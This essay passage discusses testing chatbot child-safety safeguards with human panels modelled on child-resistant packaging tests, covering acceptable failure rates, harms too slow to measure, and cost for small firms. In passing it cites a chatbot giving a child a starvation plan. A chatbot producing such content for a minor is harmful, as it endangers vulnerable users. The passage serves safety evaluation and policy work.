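Another worry is that a pass mark makes a known amount of harm acceptable. CPSC described its own child test as allowing "a liberal 20% failure rate". A parent whose daughter received a starvation plan would not be comforted that 95% of accounts did not. But failures happen whether or not anyone counts them, and without a limit a company can launch a safeguard that fails 30% of the time. Researchers already have to choose their own limits. Stewart and colleagues found no regulation or earlier study that gave an acceptable rate, so they used 5% for wrongly judging a child to be over 13 and 1% for wrongly judging one to be over 18.

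A more practical danger is that companies will stop improving their products once they reach the limit. If the organizers published every product's failure counts, parents could choose a product with one failure over one with ten. A regulator could also lower the limit as the best products improved.

Panels can't measure harms that are very rare or very slow. An hour of testing can't reproduce six months in which a girl gradually comes to talk about food only with a chatbot. Packaging tests also don't measure poisoning directly, but a child who can't open a bottle can't swallow the pills in it. The link between refusing a request and preventing harm is weaker, because a teenager refused a diet plan can look for one elsewhere. Passing the panels should therefore be a condition for launching a safeguard, but a company should not present it as evidence that the safeguard prevents illness.

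Cost is a serious problem for small firms. If each participant cost $150, including the tester's time, the two panels would cost $60,000 before analysis. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for a start-up with three employees.

Testing in stages, as packaging testers do with children, would reduce the cost. BSI reports that the European child test usually needs only 30 to 60 children. A small firm that builds on a larger company's model could rely on that company's results if it left the safeguards and the age check unchanged and passed the automated tests. Because a product with 10,000 users can harm a teenager as badly as one with 900 million, even a small firm would need its own panels if it altered the safeguards.
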